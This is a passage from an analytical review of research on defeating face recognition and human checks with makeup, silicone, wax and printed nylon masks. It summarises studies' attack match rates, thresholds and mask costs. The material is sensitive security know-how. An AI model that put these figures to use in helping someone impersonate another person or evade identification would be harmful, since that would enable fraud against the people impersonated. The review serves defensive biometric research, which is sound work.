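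A separate group of 20 people rated the same pictures for uncanniness on a seven-point scale. The silicone masks averaged 4.5 and the real faces 2.7. A guard may therefore feel uneasy about a masked face without being able to say why, but the ratings don't measure whether he would act on the feeling.

### Good and poor detectors

People differ widely in how well they recognise realistic masks, and averages don't show this. Sanders and Jenkins (2018), in *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection*, ran two experiments with 30 people each. Participants saw one photograph at a time, without a time limit, and had to say whether the person was wearing a mask. They knew that half the photographs showed masks. Individual participants recognised between 5% and 100% of the silicone masks in the first experiment, and between 43% and 91% in the second. People who were good at recognising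 masks were no better or worse than others at recognising real faces. Participants who had known about such masks beforehand did no better than those who hadn't.

To find out which cues the good detectors used, Sanders and Jenkins averaged all the mask photographs into one image and all the real faces into another, then subtracted the face average from the mask average. The two averages differed most around the eyes. They repeated the subtraction with the photographs that participants had called masks and those they had called faces, once for the six most accurate people and once for the six least accurate. If a group's judgements follow the real differences, its difference image should resemble the one made from the actual masks and faces.

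They then cut the pictures into 30 horizontal strips and compared them strip by strip. Just under the eyes, the correlation with the true difference was 0.95 for the best group and 0.59 for the worst, the lowest value in the analysis. Sanders and Jenkins suggest two possible clues in this area. A mask may cover the lower eyelashes, or it may expose a little of the wearer's skin, in a colour that doesn't match the silicone.

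The best group was bound to resemble the true picture more closely overall, because its members were the people who had sorted the pictures correctly. The sharp drop under the eyes in the other group is more informative, but it comes from six people and does not prove that anyone was looking there. When the museum visitors explained why they thought the traveller wore a mask, they named many different parts of the face, although people are often wrong about the reasons for their own judgements.

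Psychologists call people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces super-recognisers. Robertson, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *The super-recogniser advantage extends to the detection of hyper-realistic face masks* that super-recognisers also detect masks better than other people, both without a warning and after learning that criminals use them. In the earlier passport experiment, the visitors who noticed the disguise early were hardly better at matching faces than the rest. On a standard test, those 12 visitors averaged 83% and the other 42 averaged 81%. But a comparison with only 12 detectors could easily have missed a moderate difference, and super-recognisers are much better at recognising faces than typical museum visitors. The 2024 result is a better guide for choosing checkpoint staff.

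Training might help people who are not naturally good at spotting masks. Sanders and Jenkins proposed teaching people to look under the eyes, but did not test the idea. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* reports a related experiment on computer-generated faces. The trainers pointed out typical rendering errors and gave feedback after each practice picture. Trained participants did better than untrained ones, and super-recognisers and ordinary people benefited about equally. Silicone masks have no rendering errors, so trainers would have to point out different signs, but they could use the same method.

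### Matching a disguised face to a photograph

In *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, Noyes and Jenkins (2019) asked 26 volunteers to disguise themselves however they liked and offered £50 for the most successful disguise of each kind. The volunteers could ask for props and makeup, but not for hats, scarves or masks, which a traveller would have to take off at a passport check. The disguises also had to look natural, not like fancy dress. These rules come close to the action space of non-suspicious inputs, although the volunteers were amateurs.

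Each volunteer posed for three disguised portraits. For concealment, they tried to look unlike their own work photograph. For impersonation, they imitated a colleague who already looked like them and a randomly chosen colleague of the same sex. Thirty students who knew none of the volunteers looked at 156 pairs of photographs, half of them with a disguise, and decided whether each pair showed one person or two. They were right about 95% of the undisguised pairs. Concealment lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points and impersonation by 9.

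A second group of 30 strangers received a full explanation of the disguises before they started, but did not do significantly better. At the passport desk, by contrast, most people said the traveller was wearing a mask once they had read about the fraud. Someone who knows that a face may be disguised can look for signs of a mask, but still doesn't know what the person looks like underneath.

The paper's averages imply that the strangers who knew about the disguises accepted roughly 16% of impersonations of a similar-looking colleague and 10% of those of a random one, which is the human equivalent of an attack match rate. The disguise doesn't account for about half of the 16%, because the same people also mistook similar-looking colleagues for each other about 8 or 9% of the time when nobody was disguised. An impersonator therefore benefits from choosing a similar-looking target as well as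 from the disguise.

According to Noyes and Jenkins, concealing one's identity works better than impersonating someone else because there are more ways to do it. Almost any change of hair colour makes a person look less like himself, for example, but only a change that matches the target's hair makes him look more like the target.

The last group was 30 friends and colleagues of the volunteers, who also knew about the disguises. They saw through impersonation about 98% of the time, but concealment still lowered their accuracy by 11 points. People tend to recognise familiar faces by the eyes, nose and mouth, and rely more on hair for strangers. The volunteers could easily change their hair, but changing the other features convincingly might take a professional makeup artist. Their failure to fool friends may therefore be due more to their limited skill than to the limits of makeup.

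Familiarity had a different effect in an earlier experiment. Dhamecha, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Recognizing Disguised Faces*, gave four groups of 100 people eight pairs of small printed photographs each, many showing people in wigs, false beards, glasses or surgical masks. Participants who knew the people in the photographs recognised more of the true matches, but were just as likely as strangers to mistake two different people for one. The results probably differ because nobody in these photographs was trying to imitate a particular person. The design was also weak. *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance* points out that the researchers mixed different disguises in the same pairs and assumed participants knew the models because both came from the same university department.

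Border guards seldom know the traveller, so the results for strangers are the ones that apply to them. Professional experience may not make up for not knowing the face. Noyes and Jenkins cite a 2014 study by David White and colleagues in which trained passport officers were no more accurate than students at matching unfamiliar faces, however long they had been in the job. The faces in that study were undisguised, and passport officers do different work from forensic examiners.

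### The same mask under different conditions

The experiments show that H(p, d), from the reconstructed notation for the attacker's task, also depends on the distance, the viewing time, the observer and what the observer expects. The notation includes only the person and the disguise.

The table compares people's answers when asked directly whether a person is wearing a mask. The last column is Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ζ, the difference between the shares in the two columns before it.

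| Experiment | Viewing conditions | Silicone masks called masks | Real faces called masks | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and colleagues, 2017 | Live, 20 m, wearer of the viewer's own race | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Sanders and colleagues, 2017 | Live, 5 m, wearer of another race | 71% | 22.5% | 0.49 |
| Sanders and Jenkins, first experiment | Photographs, some of them of party masks | 40.4% | 3.7% | 0.37 |
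| Sanders and Jenkins, second experiment | Photographs, without party masks | 73.7% | 8.8% | 0.65 |
| Robertson and colleagues, 2020 | Live, 2 m, after reading about mask fraud | 90% | Not measured | Unknown |

At 20 metres, people could hardly tell a silicone mask from a face of their own race. In the first row, three people out of 40 said "mask" when there was one, and one out of 40 said it when there was not. The second row combines a shorter distance with a difference of race, which had a separate effect. People more often said "mask" about someone of another race even when his face was bare. Sanders and colleagues suggest that such faces were less common on the two campuses, so passers-by suspected that the experimenters had arranged something. A guard who reasoned this way would catch more masks but also stop more innocent people from a minority.

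The two photograph experiments show that people's ability to spot a silicone mask depends heavily on what else they see. Both groups knew that half of the pictures showed masks, but the first group missed far more of the silicone ones. Half of the masks that group saw were party masks, and Sanders and Jenkins think that people separated these from everything else, including the silicone masks. A guard who has only ever seen crude masks could make the same mistake.

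Real checkpoints differ from all these tests in ways that could make masks harder or easier to spot. Masks made up half of the faces in the photograph experiments, but they are rare at a border, and people often miss things they seldom encounter. However, none of the experiments let viewers talk to the wearer. Sanders and colleagues noticed in 2017 that silicone mutes smiles and frowns, and they expected it to interfere with sounds such as b, p and m, for which the lips have to touch. Asking a traveller a few questions may therefore help an officer notice a mask.

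## Makeup that imitates another person

A traveller in makeup can smile, frown and pronounce a "b" normally, whereas difficulty with these movements might give away a silicone mask. But makeup adds hardly any material to the face, so it changes how the face looks without changing the shape underneath.

### What makeup changes in an image

According to *Spoofing Faces Using Makeup* (Chen, Dantcheva and colleagues, 2017), cosmetics can change the apparent shape of the face and the apparent shape and size of the nose, mouth, eyes and eyebrows. They can also change contrast and skin colour, and hide wrinkles, scars and moles.

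Makeup can change apparent shape because an ordinary camera records brightness, not depth. For a matt surface, roughly,

brightness = reflectance × light received

The brightness of a patch of skin is its reflectance, the share of light it sends back, multiplied by the light it receives, which depends on how directly it faces the lamp. With invented numbers, skin with a reflectance of 0.6 that receives 0.50 units of light has a brightness of 0.30. Darker skin with a reflectance of 0.4 that receives 0.75 units has the same brightness. The image alone doesn't show whether a patch is darker or turned further from the light, so pigment can make a flat cheek look hollow. The illusion depends on the light and the angle, because pigment doesn't shift as real shadows do when the head turns, and makeup doesn't change the outline of the nose in profile.

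Makeup leaves the wearer's bone structure, real depth and living skin in place, but not all of these affect the embedding. The network computes the embedding from the aligned image, which has no direct record of depth, warmth or pulse. Bone structure does affect the image, for example through the spacing of the eyes or the height of the forehead. Alignment removes differences in overall size but leaves many differences in proportion.

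In *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations*, Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch (2020) expected makeup to change the embedding more if it alters the apparent shape of the face, because recognition networks already cope well with variations in skin. They concluded that makeup can be a serious risk when it imitates both the texture and shape of the target's face, but that copying only a makeup style rarely works.

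Heavy disguises can also disrupt the alignment. In *Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework*, Taraghi, Aghaei and Ebrahimi Moghaddam (2026) collected 853 pictures of people wearing cosmetics or latex or silicone pieces. A widely used program failed to find the facial landmarks in 78 of them (9%), compared with 7 of 719 ordinary faces (1%). A newer program found the landmarks in every picture.

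### The first measurements

*Makeup Presentation Attack Potential Revisited* (Drozdowski, Grobarek and colleagues, 2021) reports that a woman used makeup to pass as a male target in a 2013 spoofing contest. This single success showed that such an attack could work, but not how often.

Chen and colleagues built the Makeup Induced Face Spoofing dataset (MIFS) from 107 transformations in YouTube tutorials in which women made themselves up as celebrities. Each transformation has two photographs of the woman before makeup, two of her after, and two of the celebrity. The team compared the photographs using a commercial program and VGG Face, a published neural network. In the commercial program, the women's bare faces scored between 0.03 and 0.61 against the celebrities, and their made-up faces scored between 0.13 and 0.77.

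The team also searched for each woman's celebrity target among 13,120 other photographs. In one case, makeup moved the target from 1,880th place in the results to first. In another, it moved the target from first to 13th, so a failed imitation can make the wearer less like the target.

Chen and colleagues did not report how many attempts passed a fixed threshold. They measured success with an index instead:

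index = 1 − min |s(A, T) − s(T₁, T₂)|

Here s(A, T) is the score between a made-up face and the target, and s(T₁, T₂) is the score between the two photographs of the target. The minimum runs over the four pairs of made-up and target photographs. An index of 1 means the imitator matches the target as well as the target's two photographs match each other.

The index is hard to interpret as a risk because it uses the most favourable of four pairs and depends on the scale of the scores. VGG Face's scores for these comparisons ranged only from about 0.3 to 0.46, yet its index values were around 0.85 or higher. Even values this high don't show that a single attempt would have passed verification.

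Rathgeb and colleagues, at Hochschule Darmstadt in Germany, supplied the missing thresholds. They used a commercial system to compare every made-up photograph in MIFS with both photographs of its target, which gave 428 attempts. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the system accepted 27 attempts (6.3%). At 1%, it accepted 73 (17.1%).

The thresholds come from 144,032 comparisons between undisguised strangers. That is enough for a false match rate of 0.1%, but at 0.001% only one or two of the comparisons score above the threshold. The system accepted no impersonation attempts at 0.001%, but this is weak evidence because a few unusual pairs of strangers determined the threshold.

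In other tests, the Darmstadt group ran Cognitec, a commercial system, and ArcFace, an open one, on MIFS and Disguised Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web (Rathgeb 2020, *Impact of facial beautification on face recognition*). Drozdowski and colleagues report attack match rates on the second collection of up to 20% at a false match rate of 0.1% and up to 50% at 1%. Even before the 2021 study, then, the result depended heavily on whose makeup the researchers tested.

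### Skilled artists and a rate of almost 70%

For their 2021 study, Drozdowski and colleagues searched the web for makeup artists who seemed highly skilled. They collected 54 pictures of artists made up as someone else, each with a picture of the target. They used only high-definition videos, picked sharp frames by hand, and avoided extreme expressions, partly covered faces and strongly turned heads. They set the thresholds using about 5 million comparisons between pictures of different people.

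The table shows the attack match rates from the 2020 test on MIFS and the 2021 test.

| False match rate | MIFS, commercial system | 2021 images, ArcFace | 2021 images, commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 37% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 69% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% | 90% | 89% |

According to Drozdowski and colleagues, the EU border agency Frontex recommends a false match rate of 0.1% for several practical uses. At that setting, the attack match rate was about 11 times as high as in the 2020 test.

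These artists' imitations scored much closer to the real person on average. On the commercial system's scale, strangers in the 2020 test averaged 0.057, genuine pairs 0.945 and imitators 0.168, about an eighth of the way from a stranger to the real person. In 2021, imitators averaged 0.596, about 60% of the way.

With ArcFace, makeup imitators covered only 39% of the distance to their targets on average, yet most of them matched at a false match rate of 0.1%. This can happen because the threshold has to be well below genuine users' usual scores to accept them when they score unusually low.

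Drozdowski and colleagues attribute the high rate to the artists' skill, which probably explains much of it, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. MIFS includes varied expressions, lighting, poses and resolutions, while the 2021 team selected for quality. Chen and colleagues also had to find photographs of the celebrities. They chose those that looked most like the made-up faces, which helped the imitators, but some of the women may have copied other photographs or worked from memory. The 2021 team took the target's picture from the same source as the imitation, so it was more likely to be the one the artist had used.

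To isolate the effect of the artist's skill, researchers could ask artists with different amounts of experience to imitate the same targets on the same faces, and photograph every result with one camera, but none of these studies did so.

### How far to trust the 70%

The commercial system's 68.5% corresponds to only 37 matches in 54 attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 79% if the attempts are independent, but they probably are not. The collection contains only seven pictures of the impersonators without makeup. If each shows a different artist, seven people produced all 54 imitations, and the interval is too narrow as an estimate for skilled artists in general.

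The artists also chose which imitations to post, which can inflate the measured success rate. As an invented example, suppose an artist tries 100 imitations, 40 of which would match, and posts the best 50, including all 40. A researcher who collects the posted images would find a success rate of 80%, twice the true rate. The artists controlled the lighting, lens and any retouching too, whereas a passport gate uses its own camera and lighting.

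This selection matters less for an intruder who can pass as any one of 1,000 employees, because he can pick the one he can most easily imitate, practise at home and discard the failures, much as an artist does before posting. A thief with a stolen phone has to imitate its owner, and may never see the picture the phone stored at enrolment. The 70% figure is probably too high for him, even if he hires an excellent artist. Someone with a stolen passport is in between, because he cannot choose the face but can study the photograph.

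Drozdowski and colleagues also tested whether the artists had succeeded because they already looked like their targets. Without makeup, the artists scored about as low against their targets as strangers do. Some imitated a person of the other sex or of a very different age and still matched. The team concluded that skill matters much more than initial appearance.

The data support a weaker conclusion, that an impersonator can succeed without initially resembling the target. They cannot show how much an initial resemblance would help, because hardly any of the artists had one. But earlier work that Drozdowski and colleagues cite found higher success rates when attacker and target shared traits such as sex, age, eye distance or forehead height, which agrees with what Noyes and Jenkins found for human observers.

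None of the vulnerability studies asked people whether the made-up faces looked real. Chen and colleagues say that the women in the tutorials wanted to look like a celebrity to human viewers, but makeup can create a striking resemblance and still be obvious. Makeup that looks convincing in a selected video frame may look thick to an officer 2 metres away. The 70% is therefore an attack match rate for good imitations in general, and the rate for imitations that would also pass as non-suspicious is unknown.

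### Hiding behind makeup

The same pictures can be used to measure concealment by comparing each artist's made-up face with their bare one. Drozdowski and colleagues made this comparison with a separate set of 88 made-up images. They also tested 366 images of people in everyday makeup, who should match their bare faces. Each cell gives the rate for ArcFace, then for the commercial system.

| False match rate | Concealment attempts that succeed | Everyday makeup wearers turned away |
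|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 96% / 98% | 7.1% / 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 88% / 90% | 1.1% / 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 67% / 77% | 0.5% / 1.1% |
| 1% | 41% / 71% | 0.5% / 0% |

At a false match rate of 0.1%, concealment and impersonation succeed about equally often. By contrast, the amateurs in Noyes and Jenkins's experiment were far better at concealment than at impersonation, perhaps because imitating someone closely takes more skill than changing one's appearance. The artists here were trying to resemble someone else, so hiding their own identity was a by-product.

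A stricter threshold stops more impersonators but helps people who want to hide. Lowering the false match rate from 0.1% to 0.001% cuts successful impersonation from 69% to between 10% and 20%, but makes concealment almost certain to work. The stricter threshold also rejects about one in 14 people wearing ordinary makeup. An operator who worries about impostors at a door might accept these drawbacks, but the same change would make a watch list ineffective against people trying to avoid recognition.

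Makeup that looks dramatic to people may not hide the wearer from a face recognition system. In one example from the study, heavy makeup covered the whole face, the upper lip seemed to have a different shape, and the hair had a new colour and style. Both systems still recognised the person at a false match rate of 0.1%.

### Makeup that adds years

Someone hiding their identity can also use makeup to look older. Kotwal, Mostaani and Marcel (2020), in *Detection of Age-Induced Makeup Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, recorded more than 200 videos of people in old-age makeup and more than 200 of people without it. Professional artists applied the makeup, according to Drozdowski and colleagues. The makeup lowered a neural network's median matching score by 14%.

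Drozdowski and colleagues take a drop of about this size as confirmation that the attack is feasible. But a lower median doesn't show how many people fell below the threshold. The phone owner in the earlier invented example scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.40. A 14% drop would leave him at 0.61, so the phone would still open. The drop matters more for people who were already close to the threshold, perhaps because their stored photograph is old or poor.

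Age makeup may be less conspicuous to human observers than makeup that imitates another person. Kotwal and colleagues say it is hard to detect because it closely resembles a genuine bare face, and an elderly traveller is not unusual at a gate. It may also be less effective at fooling the face comparison. There is little evidence for either difference, since nobody has tested both kinds of makeup on the same wearers and the same system.

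Looking older is more directly useful where software estimates age. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested seven models on photographs with digitally added stubble, moustaches, eye makeup or lipstick. In the worst case, stubble reversed 61% of the results that had correctly classed someone as under age. The average for stubble was 20.8%, according to Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution*.

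These age-check models don't compare identities, so their errors don't indicate how often impersonation succeeds. They do illustrate what happens when no person is watching. Children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) described using makeup, lighting and costumes to look older, and one mentioned a Santa beard. A shop assistant would recognize the beard as a disguise, but in an unattended age check, a disguise doesn't have to look natural to a person.

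### When makeup counts as an attack

A detector can treat a printed photograph or a silicone mask as evidence of an attack in itself, because few people have an innocent reason to show one to a passport gate. Rathgeb and colleagues point out, however, that wearing makeup must not by itself count as an attack, since many women wear it daily.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 travellers wear makeup and one of those 300 is imitating somebody else. A detector that flags every made-up face would catch the impostor but also stop 299 innocent people. An operator can ask everyone to take off their glasses, but asking them to wash off their makeup would be slow and intrusive.

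Whether a made-up face is a presentation attack depends on the wearer's intent. If two women wear identical makeup at a passport gate, and one presents her own passport while the other presents her sister's, only the second is attacking the system, although the camera records the same kind of face in both cases. A detector can partly account for this by comparing the face with the stored photograph of the person the wearer claims to be, instead of looking for makeup alone.

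Concealment is harder to define in practice, because a person in a watch-list search doesn't claim an identity. If the system misses a woman in heavy makeup, she may have meant to hide, or she may wear it every day. The image could be the same either way, but testers would record an attack in the first case and an ordinary recognition error in the second.

Chen and colleagues stress that the women in the MIFS dataset were not trying to deceive a face recognition system, so a strict reading of the definition would exclude all 107 transformations. Researchers treat them as attacks because an attacker could wear the same makeup. This is reasonable for measuring vulnerability but riskier for training a detector, which may learn to recognise makeup in general. Rathgeb and colleagues suggest this may have happened with Kotwal and colleagues' detector for age makeup, because it also performed well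 on faces with beauty makeup.

### What is known about current systems

The 2020 and 2021 figures describe the systems of those years. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report an attack match rate for makeup that imitates a chosen person on current recognition models. Taraghi and colleagues call disguise makeup underexplored, and their 2026 paper measures how well detectors find it, not how often wearers match a target. *AIFR* (2026) tests the recognition models ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace, but for recognising genuine users in pictures with computer-generated makeup. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) covers computed patterns for concealment rather than imitation.

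Better recognition of undisguised faces does not guarantee that the old rates have fallen. In the 2021 study, at a false match rate of 0.001%, the commercial system wrongly rejected only 0.08% of genuine pairs without makeup, compared with 0.54% for ArcFace. But it accepted 20% of the imitations, compared with 10% for ArcFace. These were 11 and 5 successful attempts, so the difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that the more accurate system is safer. A network that is very good at recognising a person despite changes in light, age and hairstyle might also recognise that person in a good imitation, or it might rely more on proportions that makeup cannot alter, and only testing could show which.

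Such a test would be easy to start, because Hochschule Darmstadt's *HDA Facial Makeup Presentation Attack Database* (2021) is open to researchers on request. A team could run the 54 imitations through a current model with the threshold set at one false match in a million, ten times stricter than any setting in the 2021 study. That would show whether newer models reject the same pictures, but measuring how often real attackers succeed would require new artists, assigned targets and a record of every failure.

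## Silicone and fabric masks

Unlike makeup, a mask can cover the whole face with a surface of a different shape, so the camera may record little of the wearer except the eyes. The mask's material and the face it shows largely determine whether it fools a face recognition system, a guard or both.

### Four kinds of mask

| Kind of mask | Can it impersonate a named person? | Does it move with the face? | Would it pass a bystander? |
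|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid, of resin, plastic or paper | Yes, if it copies that person | No | Unlikely at close range |
| Silicone, showing an invented face | Only by chance | Partly | Often, especially from a distance |
| Silicone, custom-made to copy a real person | Yes | Partly | Plausibly, but direct evidence is lacking |
| Fabric, printed with a photograph | Yes, if the photograph shows that person | It stretches with the face | Unlikely at close range |

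In the last column, only the second row is based on experiments, by Sanders and colleagues and by Robertson and colleagues. The other entries are judgements. A rigid mask cannot smile or speak, and printed cloth has a weave and a flat mouth, so neither is likely to fool someone in conversation, though both may look more convincing in a still picture.

Researchers studied rigid masks first. *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists collections from 2013 and 2016 that contain between 12 and 26 masks each. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found face recognition highly vulnerable to 3D masks. A face recognition system could match these masks to their targets, but a guard would probably have stopped the wearer, so they are poor examples of non-suspicious inputs.

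A silicone mask of an invented face may fool a guard, but it matches a particular employee only by luck, so it mainly suits concealment. A full mask hides nearly everything the network uses, so its wearer should score about as low against his own photograph as a stranger would. The main collections of mask videos are used for research on detecting masks. One has 65 videos of people in silicone masks, gathered from the internet, and another has 1,350 videos made with latex and paper masks. Singh and colleagues report that a commercial system performed worse on the second collection, which is consistent with masks concealing identity.

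Of the masks in the table, only a custom silicone mask might let an attacker impersonate a chosen person in front of a guard. It is also the most expensive, so the studies of it are small.

### Six masks and three networks

Bhattacharjee, Mohammadi and Marcel carried out the first of these studies, *Spoofing Deep Face Recognition with Custom Silicone Masks* (2018), at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. A special-effects company made masks of six people for about $4,000 each. Two people wore each mask in turn, and the team also filmed it on a stand, fitted with glass eyes. They enrolled the six people's bare faces, then compared 160 mask videos with the faces the masks copied.

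For each of three published networks, the team chose the threshold that best separated genuine users from undisguised strangers. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the masks. The last column comes from an earlier experiment that tested the same networks on printed photographs and replayed videos.

| Network | False match rate | Attack match rate, masks | Attack match rate, photos and replays |
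|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.0% | 22.6% (16.4–29.9%) | 99.9% |
| LightCNN | 3.0% | 42.1% (34.4–50.2%) | 99.8% |
| VGG-Face | 4.2% | 57.9% (49.8–65.6%) | 97.0% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that every network accepted masks at a rate at least ten times its false match rate, a level that an earlier grading scheme classes as highly vulnerable. The ratio is about 14 for both LightCNN and VGG-Face. It can't be calculated for FaceNet because the false match rate was zero to the precision reported.

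Two of the thresholds gave a false match rate of 3% or 4%, at least 30 times the 0.1% that Frontex recommends. A real gate would use a stricter setting and should accept fewer masks. FaceNet separated genuine users from strangers without error, so any threshold in the gap between the two groups would have worked equally well. Many of the masks scored near that gap, so a slightly different threshold could have changed the 22.6% considerably. The team also set the thresholds on the same small dataset that they used for the test.

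Masks were accepted at similar rates whether people wore them or they were on stands, with no significant difference. FaceNet accepted 20.4% of worn masks and 27.5% of masks on stands, while LightCNN accepted 44.4% of worn masks and 37.3% of those on stands. Lighting may have mattered more. LightCNN accepted 48.7% of the masks under ceiling lights, 27.5% with a lamp on the left and 46.3% with a lamp on the right. The effect of side lighting is uncertain because the two sides gave different results and each figure comes from only about 40 videos.

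### Eight masks and two commercial systems

Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019), in *Custom silicone Face Masks*, tested two commercial face recognition systems, VeriLook from Neurotechnology and FaceVACS from Cognitec. They photographed eight custom silicone masks with three smartphones and used both systems, set to the manufacturers' thresholds, to compare the pictures with the real people.

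At a false match rate of 0.1%, the attack match rate ranged from 3.3% to 28.2%. When the threshold was tightened to a false match rate of 0.01%, neither system accepted any mask pictures from any of the phones, and both still accepted every genuine user. The same tightening left the makeup artists in Drozdowski and colleagues' study with attack match rates of 37% and 54%.

The zero is weak evidence because the roughly 200 mask comparisons per phone involved only eight masks. Suppose that each mask either works or doesn't. If 31% of all such masks worked, a sample of eight would still contain no working masks about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The experiment therefore cannot rule out that one custom mask in four or five would get through. The researchers also had too few comparisons to check the thresholds on their own pictures. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the roughly 700 comparisons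 between strangers for each phone would produce an expected 0.07 false matches. The genuine photographs were all taken indoors in good light, which made them easy to match.

Cognitec's software accepted 3.3% of the masks photographed with a Samsung S7 but 20.5% of those photographed with an S8. Ramachandra and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the capture conditions and the phones' optics. They kept all the masks on stands with artificial eyes, and recommend that later tests have people wear the masks and hide the edges around the eyes.

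The two studies also show why the ratio of attack match rate to false match rate is a bad measure of danger. VeriLook's worst result was an attack match rate of 28.2% at a false match rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 282. VGG-Face's ratio was only 14, but it accepted masks twice as often. A stricter threshold can raise the ratio even though fewer attacks succeed.

### Why a good copy scores below the real face

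In the Idiap study, mask scores generally fell between those of strangers and those of genuine users. A simplified model explains how a mask can be clearly different from its model and still pass. Treat the mask's embedding as the target's stored embedding t plus an unrelated part w, where t and w have length 1 and are perpendicular:

u = t + k·w, so s(u, t) = 1 / √(1 + k²)

The number k measures how much the image contains that does not belong to the target. In the invented phone example, the threshold was 0.40 and the owner scored 0.71 on a bad day. His k was about 1, because light, age and expression had changed his image. The threshold admits anything with a k below about 2.3, so a mask can be more than twice as far off as the owner and still unlock the phone. A threshold of 0.60 would lower the limit to about 1.3. Real embeddings don't split this neatly, but a strict threshold still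 rejects masks more than owners for the same reason.

Several things can add to a mask's k. The Idiap masks had eyebrows and other surface details finished by hand, and silicone reflects light differently from skin. The eyes were either the wearer's or glass, never the target's, so comparing worn and mounted masks cannot show how much the wrong eyes lowered the score. A printed photograph avoids most of these errors because it is made from an image of the real person, which may explain why photographs matched so much more often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that their masks were less realistic than the photographs and replays.

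Wax figures suggest how well a better copy could work. Jia and colleagues collected 2,300 pairs of pictures of celebrities and their wax figures. The figures have sculpted eyes and styled hair, with no wearer underneath. VeriLook matched 76% of the figures when the two pictures came from different scenes, and 88% when the celebrity and the figure stood in the same photograph. At the same 0.1% setting, it had accepted at most 28% of the silicone masks, although the two teams may have used different versions of the software. Face++, an online service, matched 92% and 96% respectively at a nominal error rate of 0.001%, close to how often it matched two pictures of the real celebrity.

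The higher figures overstate an attacker's likely success, because an attacker cannot arrange to have the same pose, light and camera as in the stored photograph. The lower figures are more credible, and they suggest that the silicone masks had limited success because they were poorly made, and that face comparison has no general ability to reject a copy.

Unlike the silicone studies, the wax study also measured both how often people took the fakes for real faces and how often a face recognition system matched them. Twenty volunteers judged whether faces in the collection were real, and accepted 27% of the wax figures. Face++ matched 94% of the figures overall. If the volunteers' pictures were typical of the collection, between about 22% and 27% of the figures would both pass for a real face and match, however the two results are related, since at most 6% of the figures failed to match. The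 volunteers knew that they were looking for fakes, so an unsuspecting guard might accept more. But a wax figure can't be worn, and a still picture shows fewer signs of a fake than a live face does.

### Masks against phones in 2026

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *UiAs*, report much higher success with worn masks. A genuine user enrolled on a phone or tablet, and another participant tried to unlock it while wearing a mask that copied the user's face. In 30 attempts per device, the masks succeeded 37%, 63%, 73% and 83% of the time across four manufacturers, which the paper does not name. Flat attacks failed on all four manufacturers' devices.

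These rates cover the whole device, including any detector, so they correspond to the standard's IAPAR, not to an attack match rate. They also explain why someone might pay for a mask. A photograph is cheaper and matches better, so a thief would prefer one unless the phone rejects flat images.

The masks fooled open recognition models in 56% of attempts on FaceNet, 86% on AdaFace, 92% on GhostFaceNet and 96% on ArcFace. The FaceNet rate is more than twice the Idiap result, but the masks and test conditions differed, so this does not prove that masks have improved.

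More accurate face recognition networks do not consistently accept more masks, although *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* links better recognition to more effective attacks, based on studies of prints and replays. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, list accuracies on a standard set of photographs of 99.2% for FaceNet, 99.5% for ArcFace and 99.8% for AdaFace. Of these three, FaceNet accepted the fewest masks in 2026, but AdaFace did not accept the most. In the Idiap study, the network with the fewest errors on bare faces also accepted the fewest masks.

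Chen, Lyu and colleagues estimate that a customised mask costs about $2,000, half the price of the Idiap masks. They also argue that an attacker no longer needs the target's cooperation. The people copied for the Idiap masks sat for a 3D scan and measurements, but newer software can estimate the shape of a face from several photographs on social media. Their paper proposes a detector for such masks, so they have an interest in showing that the threat is serious. No other team has repeated the test yet.

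### Printed nylon

The cheapest way to wear a chosen person's face is to print it on cloth. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) bought 28 stretchable masks from an online seller, each printed with a different face, and recorded the masks in four ways with an iPhone 11 Pro.

| Where the mask was | Images |
|---|---|
| On a person's face | 11,627 |
| On the back of a person's head | 20,794 |
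| On a mannequin's face | 9,375 |
| On the back of a mannequin's head | 9,422 |

Twenty-five people and three mannequins wore the masks. People add movement, while mannequins keep the mask still, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the material. The collection also includes 3,760 images of 100 people's bare faces.

Only the first row, 23% of the attack images, shows the mask used as a disguise. Neither a face on the back of a head nor a mannequin at a gate would fool anyone nearby. Gilmer and colleagues would call these unconstrained inputs, which are useful to someone alone with a phone.

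Manasa and colleagues tested five detectors, the best of which had error rates of about 2% on masks worn over the face. They did not measure how often the masks match the people they show, so their claim that the masks pose a significant threat rests on how realistic, cheap and easy to copy the masks are. They write that a mask on the face preserves the target's three-dimensional geometry. But elastic cloth takes the shape of whatever is under it, so the nose and cheekbones must be mostly the wearer's, with the target's features stretched over them. From the front, the mask could still match the target well, as a photograph does.

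The existing images are not enough to measure this. The masks show Caucasian, Asian and African faces, but all 100 people photographed without masks were Asian, so researchers would have to find genuine photographs of the target elsewhere for at least some of the masks.

### Masks outside the laboratory

In 2010, a young man boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Vancouver wearing a mask that disguised him as an elderly man. He took it off during the flight and asked for asylum on arrival. As far as is known, only people checked him. Jia and colleagues include an airport fooled by a silicone mask among their examples of deceived face recognition systems. If they mean this passenger, the case is evidence that a mask can deceive staff rather than software.

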